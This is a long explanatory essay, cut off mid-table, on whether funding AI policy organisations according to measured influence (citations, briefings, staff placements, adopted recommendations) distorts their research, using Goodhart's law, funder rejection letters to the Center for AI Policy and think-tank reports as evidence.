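# How funding AI policy organisations for measured influence can distort their research

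## What does it mean to fund an AI policy organisation for its influence?

AI policy organisations are think tanks, university centres and advocacy groups that try to improve how governments and companies handle artificial intelligence. Many of them depend on grants from foundations and wealthy donors, who have to decide every year or two which organisations should get more money. An obvious way to decide is to check whether anyone in power used the work. *Measured influence* means any recorded sign of this sort, including citations in official documents, briefings held for officials, recommendations adopted and staff who move into government jobs. A funder pays for influence when it uses such signs to help decide who gets or keeps a grant. The worry is that organisations funded this way will learn to offer officials ideas they already like and stop telling them things they don't want to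 hear.

### What the organisations do, and who pays

In late 2020, the field's largest funder, Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), described its grants in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. They funded research into how AI may develop and which policies would help, advocacy for particular measures, advice and training for governments and companies, and efforts to bring capable people into the field. GovAI, then a group at Oxford University, got money for research, and CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies security and technology, got money for advice. Similarly, Longview Philanthropy, which helps very rich donors choose grants, says its grantees try to shape American and European rules for the most capable AI systems, prepare people for government jobs, and arrange talks between Americans and Chinese on AI and arms control.

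An advocacy group that changes no minds has failed at its job, but how widely a research group is read doesn't show whether its findings are correct. Many organisations do both advocacy and research, which makes it hard to judge them by a single standard.

Most of the money comes from a few funders. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest by a small grantmaking platform, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants in 2025 at $409 million, more than twice the combined total of the other funders in its main table. Its projections for 2026 are about $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, $200 million from Longview, and around $100 million each from two European foundations, Macroscopic and Astralis. These sums cover technical research as well as policy, and many are best guesses. None of those five funders takes general applications, though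 Coefficient Giving runs open calls on set themes. An organisation that disappoints its main funder therefore has few other places to seek money.

At a conventional foundation, a grant starts with a proposal. The MacArthur Foundation asks applicants to describe the planned activities, who will run them and how they will be evaluated, and to send budgets and audited accounts. A programme officer writes an analysis for the foundation's leadership, and successful applicants sign a grant agreement. Some funders, especially in development aid, also want a *results framework*, which is a table that links activities to expected results and gives each result an indicator and a target. The funder and applicant agree on it before the grant starts. The most common form is the *logical framework*, or logframe.

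Coefficient Giving works less formally. Its staff find most grantees themselves, and after paying out a grant they may ask for occasional updates. An earlier version of its guidance, from when the foundation was called Open Philanthropy, mentions a phone call or a form about every six months, which replaces formal reports for most grants. When a grant nears its end, staff investigate again before renewing it. In one set of renewal instructions, probably written for animal welfare groups rather than AI ones, Coefficient Giving asks for a budget, goals for the next two years, and the organisation's top accomplishments with evidence of progress.

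An AI policy organisation would probably put measures of its influence on such a list, so measured influence can play a part in a renewal even where nobody set a target for it. *Core funding*, meaning money for an organisation as a whole with no project or target attached, removes the results framework, but the organisation still has to ask for the next grant.

### Why funders cannot wait for the results

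A funder can sometimes trace the effect of its grant almost all the way to a policy result. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on nuclear proliferation. Ash Carter and others wrote its report on the control of Soviet nuclear weapons and presented the findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Later that year, the two senators introduced a law to help former Soviet states decommission their arsenals. According to Open Philanthropy, the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads by 2013. Open Philanthropy cites this history as an inspiration for its AI grants.

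According to an Open Philanthropy footnote, Carter discovered at the briefing that the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme, so it is unclear how much credit the report should get for the law. *Attribution* means assigning credit for a policy decision to a particular organisation. *Counterfactual influence* is the difference between the decision a government made and the one it would have made without that organisation. Nobody can observe that difference, even in this case, where there are warheads to count.

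Funders of AI policy have much less to count. Open Philanthropy was thinking of software that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and it most wanted to prevent catastrophes that might be years away and might never happen. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening in any given year and that a good policy would halve that. The chance of avoiding one for ten years would then be about 90 percent without the policy and 95 percent with it, so a funder who saw no catastrophe in that time would have learned almost nothing about whether the grant helped.

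A catastrophe would also be weak evidence about whether an organisation's advice was good. If one happened after a government had taken the advice, the advice may have been bad, or good but too weak. The government may also have carried it out badly, or the advice may have made a likely disaster somewhat less likely. Rival organisations could each argue that their own proposal would have worked, and nobody could test those claims.

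Funders are also often unsure which way a policy pushes. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or might increase it by giving an advantage to states with lower safety standards. Open Philanthropy calls this "sign uncertainty" and gives a worked example. Take a $1 million grant with a 60 percent chance of doing nothing and a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its expected value is

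0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 a unit.

Now let the grant also be capable of harm, with a 40 percent chance of doing nothing, a 20 percent chance of 100 units of damage and the same 40 percent chance of 100 units of benefit:

0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = 20 units, or $50,000 a unit.

Open Philanthropy's example can be extended to measured influence. Suppose a grant does nothing when no government adopts the advice, and has an effect, good or bad, when some government does. The harmless grant then leads to an adopted recommendation 40 percent of the time, and the grant that can do damage leads to one 60 percent of the time. A funder who counted adoptions would prefer the second grant, even though it is worth half as much.

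It is reasonable for funders to want influence. A report can't protect anyone if no official reads it, and Open Philanthropy says it funds influence so that good ideas get implemented. Influence is also about the closest thing to the real goal that a funder can see within the life of a grant. It is therefore a *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for what the funder wants but cannot observe.

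### Where the measures sit between the grant and its effect

Programme evaluators have standard terms for the steps between an organisation's work and its effects. INTRAC's *Outputs outcomes and impact* (2024), a guide for charities, describes a chain in which inputs pay for activities, activities lead to outputs, outputs start to bring about outcomes, and outcomes contribute to impact. The terms come mostly from development aid, although the OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* recommends them for any field of public policy. Definitions vary, and *Outcomes and Impacts of Development Interventions* (2018) found sixteen distinct elements in the ones it compared. Simple definitions are enough for AI policy. An *output* is what an organisation produces, an *outcome* is what others do differently because of it, and *impact* is the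 lasting effect on the world.

In a hypothetical example, a foundation gives the Harbour Institute $600,000 over two years to work on incident reporting rules, which require AI companies to tell a regulator when one of their systems causes serious harm.

| Stage | What happens | Measured influence at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and activities | Three researchers interview engineers and regulators and draft a report | None |
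| Output | The Institute publishes the report and briefs ministry officials eight times | Briefings held |
| Between output and outcome | A parliamentary committee cites the report; one of the researchers takes a job at the ministry | Citations, staff placements |
| Outcome | The ministry adopts the rule and companies begin to report incidents | Adopted recommendations |
| Impact | The regulator spots a dangerous fault early and fewer people come to harm | None |

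The Institute produces the briefings itself, though officials have to attend them. The citation and the new job required someone outside the Institute to act, but policy may not have changed. The adopted rule comes closest to the goal, but it counts as an outcome only if the ministry acted because of the Institute. If civil servants had drafted the same rule a year earlier, the Institute could still report an adopted recommendation even though it had no counterfactual influence.

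The last row has no measure. The foundation cares about whether incident reporting prevents harm, but nothing in the right-hand column measures that. If the Institute's researchers had instead concluded that reporting achieves little and that the regulator needs the power to shut systems down, officials who dread a fight with the industry might have done nothing. The column would then be nearly empty, even though the work could have been just as good, or better. The two cases differ in *acceptability*, which means how welcome a proposal already is to those who would have to adopt it, whatever its merit.

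### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known warning about proxies comes from central banking. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each country tended to choose the measure of money that had so far moved most steadily with incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, remarked on this at the Reserve Bank of Australia's conference in Sydney that July. He said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

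In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart describes his law as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He adds that the people who set targets also want to show success, so they may hesitate to intervene when they notice someone manipulating the result. The same could be true in grantmaking. A programme officer whose grantees report a long list of adopted recommendations has little reason to ask how each one came about.

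The popular wording of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an essay on the auditing of British universities. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law* notes that she was writing about examination results. Her wording is catchier than Goodhart's but also stronger, since he described only a tendency.

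Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on how to evaluate social programmes, reached a similar conclusion at about the same time, and arguably earlier (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In one of Campbell's examples, a school experiment in Texarkana, outside contractors were paid according to how much their pupils' test scores rose, and they taught the pupils the answers to the test.

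Two things went wrong in Texarkana. The scores stopped showing how much the pupils knew, which is Goodhart's point, and the teaching got worse, which is the second half of Campbell's. Manheim and Garrabrant call it a *Goodhart effect* when optimisation breaks the statistical link between a goal and its proxy, and they distinguish four kinds. In grantmaking, this means that the link between measured influence and good policy weakens once funders select or reward organisations by measured influence. That could happen without the research getting worse. If every organisation learned to log its briefings more diligently, for example, the numbers would go up and become a weaker indicator of good policy.

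Goodhart's law and Campbell's law have not been proven. Goodhart was half joking, and Campbell conceded that the supporting evidence was mostly anecdotal. Both laws give good reason to look for distortion in AI policy research, but they don't show that it exists.

### The claim, in three parts

The claim that paying for influence distorts research is really three claims:

1. **Funders reward influence.** Organisations with more measured influence get more money than equally good organisations with less.
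2. **Organisations respond.** They change what they study, what they recommend or how bluntly they write, so as to have more influence to show.
3. **The response makes the analysis worse.** Policymakers get advice that is less accurate or less complete than they would have had otherwise.

What a funder rewards and how organisations behave can vary independently. A funder may count citations without changing its grantees' work, because they have other donors or strong convictions. Organisations may tone down their policy proposals for a funder who never wanted that, because they have guessed wrong about what wins a renewal. They may also do so for reasons that have little to do with grants, such as keeping access to a minister.

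A research group can respond to this kind of funding without harming its work. If it wants officials to use its research, it might write shorter reports or find out which legal powers a regulator has, and its analysis would improve. Softening a proposal may even make it more accurate, if the original overstated its case. The response is harmful when researchers choose their conclusions or questions based on what officials will find acceptable.

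The second claim can also be true of the field as a whole even if it is false of every organisation in it. If blunt organisations lose their grants and agreeable ones keep theirs, the advice that reaches governments will shift even if no researcher changes what they write.

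## How do AI policy funders judge influence today?

The large AI policy funders don't appear to publish targets that organisations must meet for citations, briefings or laws. They do care about influence, but their staff and advisers judge it informally and seldom tell applicants how they weighed it. The claim that funders reward influence is therefore partly true, but it is hard to test because there is no scoring table to compare with the grants.

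### What the funders publish

The most detailed public criteria are in Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, an open call for AI governance proposals that closed in January 2026. Staff weigh six considerations "holistically": a plausible account of how the project would make an AI catastrophe less likely or less severe, a record of managing similar projects, good judgement under uncertainty, whether the applicant has spotted the main risks, whether the budget is reasonable, and whether the grant is a suitable size.

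Influence is not on this list, but it can still count as part of an applicant's track record, especially at renewal. A new grantee usually gets between $200,000 and $2 million a year for one or two years, and Coefficient Giving considers another grant, possibly a larger one, once it has more evidence of success. The call does not define success, so if a research group wrote an excellent report that no official used, whoever handled the renewal would have to decide whether that counted.

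Core funding is harder to get. An organisation needs a solid record of "impactful work", and its plans should stay close to what has already succeeded. Coefficient Giving advises organisations that want to do something very different to apply for a project grant instead. The money with the fewest conditions therefore goes to organisations that have already persuaded the funder that their work had an effect and that plan to continue it.

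Other parts of the call leave more room for unwelcome analysis. Coefficient Giving was willing to fund research arguing that a current policy proposal would be unfeasible or unwise, and it expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff. It also suggested testing research ideas by asking whether any of the likely findings would have concrete implications for strategy or policy. A study can pass that test before anyone has read it, because the test depends on the study's relevance rather than its uptake.

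Longview publishes a list of questions it considers but gives no weights for them. When it recommends a grant to a donor, it predicts the key outcomes and estimates how likely each one is. These predictions are the closest any of these funders comes to setting a target, but Longview writes them for the donor, not for the organisation that would have to meet them.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many smaller grants, does score applications numerically. One manager takes charge of each application and scores it from −5 to +5, and other managers may add their own scores. The fund makes the grant if the average is above a threshold, which used to vary between 2.0 and 2.5 and had risen to 2.9 when the fund described the procedure.

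However, these scores don't measure influence or any other single thing. One manager might give a 4 because the analysis is sound, and another because the applicant knows the right people in government. One of the fund's managers says it deliberately includes people with different principles and has no universal criteria.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund relies on recommenders. Applicants receive their comments anonymously and can ask one round of questions.

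### What the Center for AI Policy was told

The best evidence on how funders apply their criteria comes from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that lobbied Congress for AI safety laws. It was a 501(c)(4), a type of American non-profit that can lobby far more freely than an ordinary charity but whose donors get no tax deduction. Open Philanthropy, Longview, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Macroscopic all turned it down. In June 2025 its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, published the funders' replies with a long criticism of how they make decisions. By then the Center could no longer pay its staff and had ceased operations.

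Open Philanthropy gave the fullest explanation. It thought highly of the Center's policy ideas and acknowledged its progress in reaching policymakers, but concluded that "the counterfactual impact does not clear our especially high bar" for advocacy groups of this type, for which money is scarce. It had doubts about the Center's "political aptitudes", and found the lobbying record better than it had first thought but still too weak to make a compelling case for a grant. It thought the Center was good at developing detailed policy and, to some extent, at educating officials, work that an ordinary charity could do.

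So the field's largest funder weighed the influence the Center had already had and the influence it seemed likely to have. The letter contained no score, benchmark or comparison with a group that had done better.

The other replies were less detailed. Longview thought the Center was doing good work but saw more promising opportunities in AI policy than its donors could fund. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a standard rejection in March 2024, saying it had too many applications to give feedback. Macroscopic decided against a grant after talking to its advisers. One recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund admitted to "mainly deferring to what DC people told me". Others thought rival organisations had done more to bring about "counterfactual policy changes", but did not name any.

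Green-Lowe's main complaint was that nobody had told him in advance what the Center had to achieve. He asked how many bills Open Philanthropy thought the Center should have edited for $2 million, how often the press should have cited it, and how many meetings it should have had with officials. He wrote that if he had known the answers in 2023, he might have refused the work or changed the Center's plans.

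He was used to a different system. For five years he had worked at HomeBase, which ran yearly grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 American counties. Its judges used a written scoring guide. For example, a housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. HomeBase then published the scores.

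Green-Lowe sent his criticism to the five funders a week before he published it. Several people corrected details, but he still believed that the funders had no formal criteria for most AI governance grants. One grantmaker defended the vagueness, arguing that advocates with a target for meetings might arrange hundreds of useless ones. Green-Lowe thought a better scoring guide could mostly prevent such Goodhart effects. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any functional fund in the world had formal criteria. The manager's main concern about the Center was that it might be diluting its message to gain influence.

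Another manager at that fund had suggested comparing projects by the "micro-dooms" they avert per dollar. A micro-doom is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, so a project that cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points would avert 100 of them. He later decided that such estimates were too hard to get right and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on their best qualitative judgement.

One major donor described to Green-Lowe a method of estimating how much good an organisation's favoured laws would do if they passed, and then asking how close they had come to passing. Green-Lowe could not see why this counted against the Center. He argued that its bills were less likely to pass than those of most other groups, but would do much more good.

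A made-up example shows why the two sides could disagree. One group raises the chance that a modest disclosure bill passes from 40 to 50 percent, and the bill would be worth 10 units of benefit. Another raises the chance of a strict licensing law from 1 to 2 percent, and that law would be worth 200 units. The expected gains are

0.10 × 10 = 1 unit for the disclosure bill, and

0.01 × 200 = 2 units for the licensing law.

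On these figures, the second group deserves the money. But a funder can watch the disclosure bill clear a committee, whereas nobody can observe a chance rising from 1 to 2 percent, and the 200 is a guess. In principle the method isn't biased against unpopular laws, but in practice the result depends heavily on how far the funder trusts guesses about laws that have never come close to a vote.

The Center's case is limited evidence because it comes from an unsuccessful applicant, and the funders may have had reasons they left out of their letters. The Center was also an advocacy group, so the letters show little about how the same funders treat research.

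Green-Lowe's wider argument counts against the idea that funders pay for influence. He estimated that there were three researchers for every advocate working on AI governance in the United States, and he objected that funders kept paying for academic-style papers without any clear idea of who would act on them. He blamed the funders' own backgrounds, since by his rough count the grantmaking teams at the five funders had the equivalent of 19 people from research and five from political advocacy. Tax law probably also contributes, because many donors want a deduction. If funders paid strictly for effect on legislation, the field would probably employ more lobbyists.

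### Rewarding influence without counting it

If a recommender asks people in Washington which groups matter there, a group those people respect will do better than one they have never heard of. This rewards a reputation for influence more than measured influence. Applicants who realise this have a reason to stay on good terms with the people funders are likely to ask, even though nobody is counting meetings.

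One academic who has sat on funding review panels, and who advises the OECD and several governments on AI, thinks that applicants do better if they have produced something "flashy and obviously impactful". He gives the example of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI. He says that years of patient work in standards bodies and international working groups are harder for funders to assess and for donors to get excited about. Both points are only one person's impression.

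Personal trust also affects informal decisions. Open Philanthropy conceded in 2016 that it was sometimes hard to separate the case for a grant from the relationships around it. Relying on trust can be unfair to outsiders. Soren Messner-Zidell, a senior director at the Brookings Institution with over 15 years of experience in public advocacy, negotiated with Open Philanthropy for several weeks about an AI safety communications project before it turned him down without a detailed explanation. But trust can also protect honest work. A researcher whose funder has known and respected her for years can probably publish something ministers hate without losing her grant, whereas she would be penalised under a points system that counted adopted recommendations.

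### What organisations choose to report

Organisations that can't see a funder's criteria have to guess what will impress it, and their public reports suggest what those guesses are. GovAI is a useful example because it depends on several of the same funders. In 2025 its donors included Coefficient Giving, Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and its spending almost doubled to $11.9 million, from $6.07 million in 2024.

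The table compares the evidence in GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) and *Annual Report 2025* (2026) with the evidence Forethought offers potential donors on its website and in a fundraising post, *Forethought has room for more funding*. Forethought is a smaller group that researches neglected questions in AI strategy.

| Kind of evidence | GovAI, 2024 | GovAI, 2025 | Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|
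| Research | More than 60 outputs | 36 listed outputs | "Significant research progress" |
| Training | 36 fellows on three-month programmes | 74 or 81 fellows (the report has both figures) | None |
| Demand for places | 9,700 applications | 18,000 applications | None |
| Alumni careers | Jobs in government, think tanks and AI companies; a survey of alumni | Similar jobs; about 60% in longer-term AI governance roles after a year | None |
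| Access to decision-makers | Staff on loan to a British ministry and the OECD; roundtables | Staff on loan again; an event with a British minister among the speakers | None |
| Part in making rules | A vice-chair of the group drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI; comments to American agencies | The same vice-chair; expert opinions on the scope of the EU's AI Act | None |
| Effect on decisions | An international report on AI risks, the EU code and company safety policies drew on its work | Growing requests for advice from companies and governments | "Influenced some important decisions" |
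| Endorsements | None | None | Two funders and several named researchers |

Most of GovAI's figures are about people. In its 2024 report, GovAI set a target of more than 60 fellows for the following year, which it beat. It set no comparable target for its policy work, where it planned to keep advising British and European policymakers and do more in the United States. Neither report includes a count of citations or of briefings for officials, or names a recommendation that a government adopted because of GovAI.

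GovAI may have sent more specific evidence to its funders in private, and it has good reason to be discreet in public. Jack Lewars, founder of Ultra Philanthropy, which advises large donors, warns that an organisation can ruin its most important relationships by publicly claiming credit for a policy. A minister who has taken a think tank's advice may not want the think tank to say so in its annual report.

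The career figures are precise, but it is hard to tell how much of the fellows' success is due to GovAI. In the 2024 survey, the average former fellow estimated that three months at GovAI had sped up their career by a year and raised their future impact by 50 percent, but people who enjoyed a fellowship are not neutral judges of it. GovAI also accepted fewer than one in 200 applications in 2025, so it was choosing people who would probably have done well anyway. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be more informative, but neither report includes that comparison.

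In the 2025 report GovAI presented its research as well as its access, which gives donors a starting point for judging the quality of that research. It summarised five of its papers, including one which found that data centres in the United Arab Emirates are about as expensive to build and run as American ones. It also described research that raised concerns about AI companies' plans to relax their safeguards in response to competitors' releases, although advising such companies was one of GovAI's main activities that year.

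Forethought relies more on the opinions of others. Its testimonials come from people such as Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Joe Carlsmith, a former adviser at Open Philanthropy. It also tells donors that Longview and Coefficient Giving have evaluated and endorsed it. Such an endorsement saves a small donor a lot of work. But a donor who relies on it also repeats any mistake the endorser made, such as overrating a group because it is well connected.

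Funders also mention access when they explain their grants. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, described a $100,000 grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Its description noted that the Centre had worked directly with senior government officials on AI and biosecurity for several years. This is good evidence that access counts in an applicant's favour, but not that access matters more than the quality of the advice.

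### Donors who rarely check

If donors never look at results, an organisation has little to gain by improving its figures. Lewars argued in August 2026 that most donors in effective altruism, the movement behind much AI safety funding, estimate the benefits of their grants in detail before they give but never check afterwards whether the grants worked. In his experience, policy and advocacy are among the worst areas for this. Lewars sells monitoring to donors, so he has an interest in making this argument, but his description fits the letters that the Center for AI Policy received.

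He cites a survey of 22 major donors by Future Matters, a think tank in Berlin. The donors earn to give, meaning they take well-paid jobs in order to donate much of their income. Thirteen of them, including four of the six who work at leading AI companies, couldn't tell whether AI governance work achieves anything. The sample is small and leaves out the foundations that supply most of the money. Still, donors who can't tell whether the work has any effect can hardly be rewarding organisations for small differences in influence.

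A donor who asks few questions may also be easily impressed. Lewars describes a grantee that reported, as a success, that it had made 20 policy recommendations. When somebody pressed it, the grantee said that only 20 percent, which would be four, had been even partially implemented. It had led with the number of recommendations, which it controlled, and the donor had not asked how many were implemented.

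Lewars wants donors to agree on indicators in writing before they send money. The best organisations he has assessed could show him wording in an enacted law and trace it to their own publications, and he thinks such organisations should get more funding. He has also found it useful to phone congressional staff and ask how influential a group has been. If many donors took this advice, funding would depend much more on measured influence than it does now.

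### Donors with money from AI companies

The habits of new donors may soon matter more than those of current ones. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* compares the expected giving with recent American cuts to foreign aid of roughly $40 billion a year, and predicts historically large increases in the speed and scale of funding for AI safety. Much of the new donors' wealth comes from shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. Lewars expects many of these donors to have little or no grantmaking experience.

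We can mostly only predict how Anthropic employees and the OpenAI Foundation will judge policy work. *We need unhobbled donors* (2026), an essay by someone who works on AI safety communications and policy, predicts that many Anthropic employees will be too busy to choose grants and will leave the choice to trusted advisers. It also expects many to give through shared funds, which average their opinions, and some to avoid political work that seems too far from mainstream opinion and give to causes other than AI instead. It expects the OpenAI Foundation to avoid work that materially affects OpenAI's position, even without a formal rule against it. The essay is meant to persuade other donors to give quickly and boldly, so it may exaggerate how timid these donors will be.

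If the prediction about advisers is right, a few people will direct much more money than they do today, based on their informal judgements. Donors who avoid proposals outside the mainstream would also be favouring organisations with acceptable ideas before those organisations had any influence to measure.

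## What do citations, briefings and adopted recommendations record?

Suppose a funder counted influence and none of its grantees changed their behaviour in response. The counts would record real events, but the funder usually couldn't tell from them whether an organisation had made any difference, and could tell even less about whether its advice was good.

### Citations

Citations are the easiest measure to check, because outsiders can collect them. Overton, a database run by a London company, does this automatically. It downloads public documents from the websites of more than 30,000 organisations and extracts the references from each one. These organisations include think tanks and charities as well as governments, so a citation from one think tank to another can count as a policy citation even if no official has read the cited work.

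In *Overton*, Szomszor and Adie (2022) analysed the references to academic work in 4.9 million files from the database. The company that runs the database employs Adie and paid for the study. About 88 percent of the files had no references to academic work, while the 4 percent with ten or more contained 89 percent of all the references. Of the papers from 2010 to 2014 that had any policy citations, 58 percent had exactly one. A second citation would double the count for any of those papers, so small differences between organisations' citation counts mean little.

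Overton covers only public documents, not private memos or conversations. The analysis also covered only works with a DOI, the permanent identifier that journals give to papers, and left out about two million references to other policy documents. Its results therefore describe academic papers, but AI policy organisations publish much of their work as reports on their own websites.

Szomszor and Adie tested the citation counts in two ways. British research councils ask the academics they fund to list any influence on policy, and the first test compared those lists with the Overton citations for 67,702 projects. The correlation was 0.42, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. It was 0.66 for projects funded by the engineering council and 0.22 for those funded by the environmental council. By subject, it was 0.84 in management, 0.60 in economics and 0.58 in political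 science, but below 0.3 in 39 subjects.

These figures probably overstate how well citations indicate influence. A large grant tends to produce more papers, more citations and more influence to report, so citations and reported influence would rise together even if citations were a poor sign of influence. A few heavily cited projects can also dominate a correlation, which may explain the correlations of 0.98 for mechanical engineering and 0.76 for drama. Strangely, Overton's citations correlated less with the citations that academics reported (0.32) than with policy influence of all kinds (0.42). Academics reported a citation for only 1.2 percent of projects, so they may not notice most citations of their work.

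The other test used the Research Excellence Framework of 2014, in which panels graded British universities' accounts of how their research had affected life outside academia. For each university and field, Szomszor and Adie compared the share of accounts that got the top grade with the share of the underlying papers that ranked highly for policy citations. They tried three definitions of a high rank. The table gives the correlations for some of the fields closest to public policy and AI. An asterisk marks those unlikely to be due to chance (p below 0.05).

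| Field | Top 1% of papers | Top 10% | Top 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.39* | 0.52* | 0.33 |
| Education | 0.33* | 0.46* | 0.40* |
| Social work and social policy | 0.47* | 0.24 | 0.32* |
| Computer science | No result | 0.27* | 0.30* |
| Politics and international studies | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Law | No result | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Public health | 0.22 | −0.20 | 0.24 |

Only 15 of the 36 fields had a statistically significant correlation under any of the definitions. Citations correlated fairly well with the panels' grades in economics and education, but in politics and law, which matter most for AI policy, the results were indistinguishable from chance. The test was somewhat unfair to citations as a measure of policy influence, because the panels also graded commercial and cultural effects, and the grades for individual accounts were not public. Even a high correlation would have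 shown only that citations agree with a panel's opinion about influence. Neither test compared citations with whether the resulting policies worked.

Citations can also arrive too late to be counted during a grant. The academic works that policy documents cite are about ten years old on average, while a typical AI policy grant lasts one or two years. Citations to papers from 2015 peaked after only two years, which suggests that newer papers are cited sooner, but Szomszor and Adie suspect that the database's growth may explain this.

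A count also gives every citation the same weight, whatever the reason for it. *IFP Update* (2026), a newsletter from the American think tank Institute for Progress, mentions that the White House Council of Economic Advisers cited the institute's research in a report on AI. The economists may have learned something from the research, or they may have wanted a reference for something they already believed. On Think Tanks, an organisation that studies and advises think tanks, points out that officials can cite a study after a decision, simply to make the decision look legitimate. They can also cite a study to disagree with it.

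### Briefings

Organisations usually have to count briefings themselves, and a count gives every meeting equal weight. Moss, who has worked with at least seven think tanks over more than 30 years, argues in *What is Think Tank impact?* that 100 meetings may achieve less than one phone call to the right person. He describes how several organisations, without publishing a report or holding a public event, got the World Bank to drop its ban on nuclear power projects. He still considers requests for briefings a useful sign of credibility, because they show that officials want to hear from an organisation.

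Officials are more likely to want to hear from people they agree with. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff explained why lobbyists also prefer to meet legislators who agree with them. Legislators care about more issues than they have the time and staff to work on. A lobbyist can offer a legislator free research, draft text and news about what other members are planning. The legislator then needs less time and staff to work on the lobbyist's issue, and so does more of it. Many earlier theories had instead treated lobbying as a way to buy votes or change legislators' minds.

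This help is worth giving only to someone who already shares the lobbyist's goal, because an opponent would ignore it or use the time it saved to work on something else. The theory therefore predicts that lobbyists will spend most of their time with allies, even though allies need no persuading.

If this is also true of AI policy, the number of briefings depends partly on how many policymakers already favoured a proposal. Suppose 30 members of a parliament favour voluntary safety standards for AI companies and three favour a licensing law. If two equally skilled organisations each promote one of these proposals and brief every sympathetic member once, the first will report 30 briefings and the second three, whatever the merits of the proposals.

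Briefing an ally can still make a large difference. One of the three members who favour licensing might use the organisation's draft to introduce an amendment that nobody would otherwise have written. The count does not record what the member did with the briefing, so a funder would have to ask.

Hall and Deardorff were writing about legislators, and their theory may fit civil servants less well, since many of them have to consult people on all sides. On Think Tanks' *Not influential but useful* (2024) gives some evidence of partisan sorting in the US Congress, where Democrats invite liberal think tanks to testify and Republicans invite conservative ones. But it also describes how Guy Lodge, then at the left-leaning IPPR in London, started to worry about his think tank's standing if the Conservative government went more than a week or two without calling IPPR in for a talk. An invitation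 from political opponents is better evidence that officials value the analysis than one from allies, because opponents have less reason to invite the think tank for anything else.

### Staff placements

An organisation can count placements in government by keeping in touch with former staff and fellows. A person placed there may influence decisions for years, including ones nobody foresaw when the funder made the grant. But the count records only that somebody took a job, not whether they have any say over policy.

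In one second-hand story, told without names, an organisation reported that someone it had placed in government had written a memo on an AI safety decision, and that the memo had gone to the National Security Council. About a week before that report, the administration had ignored the memo and done the opposite of what it recommended. The story shows how a report of a placement can be true and still leave out the result.

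Even placing former staff in very senior government posts may not be enough to change policy. Peru kept its schools closed for two years during the COVID-19 pandemic, longer than any other country. For most of that time, its education ministers were former directors of two of the country's leading think tanks. On Think Tanks says that think tanks and education experts still failed to make a convincing case against the closures.

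### Adopted recommendations

Adopted recommendations are hard to count. Somebody has to compare an organisation's publications with a law or a government plan and decide how similar two passages must be to count as a match. The organisation also chooses how many recommendations to divide its advice into. The grantee that advertised its 20 recommendations could have published the same advice as five recommendations or 50.

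An exact match between a recommendation and a rule doesn't show that the organisation caused the rule. On Think Tanks points out that even if the government would not have thought of the rule by itself, officials might have got the idea from another organisation that was suggesting it. The rule might also have come later anyway, in which case the organisation can claim only to have sped it up. That could still be valuable in AI policy if the rule arrived before a dangerous system did.

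John Hamre, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, compared the competition for credit to the competing claims of several men to have fathered the model Anna Nicole Smith's baby. He added that public policy has no equivalent of a DNA test.

Even a perfect test would not always divide credit fairly. Suppose three think tanks recommend the same rule, and any one of them would have been enough to persuade the minister. If one had stayed silent, the rule would still have passed, so each has a counterfactual influence of zero. Now suppose the minister acts only because all three agree. The rule would have failed if any one of them had stayed silent, so each has a counterfactual influence of one rule. A funder who added up the three figures would get zero rules in the first case and three in the second, although the government adopted one rule in both.

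Adoption counts can also be low for reasons unrelated to the advice. On Think Tanks notes that the British government merged the Department for International Development with the Foreign Office even though every international development think tank in Britain opposed the merger. All of them would have scored zero, however careful their analysis was.

### Who can take credit for the AI Action Plan?

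The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is a good test case because many organisations sent advice beforehand and several commented on the result. At least three linked parts of the plan to their own work.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy said in its review of the year (IAPS, 2025) that it had contributed to the White House's AI Action Plan, "with recommendations reflected in provisions on location verification and R&D ...". Location verification means checking where exported AI chips are, to catch smuggling. *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025), a post by the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), welcomed the plan's "nod to location verification mechanisms" and added that the post's author had advocated this approach. In *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, MacKenzie wrote for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) that the plan included proposals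 ARI had shared with the administration, and listed seven.

| Part of the plan | IAPS | ARI | FAI |
|---|---|---|---|
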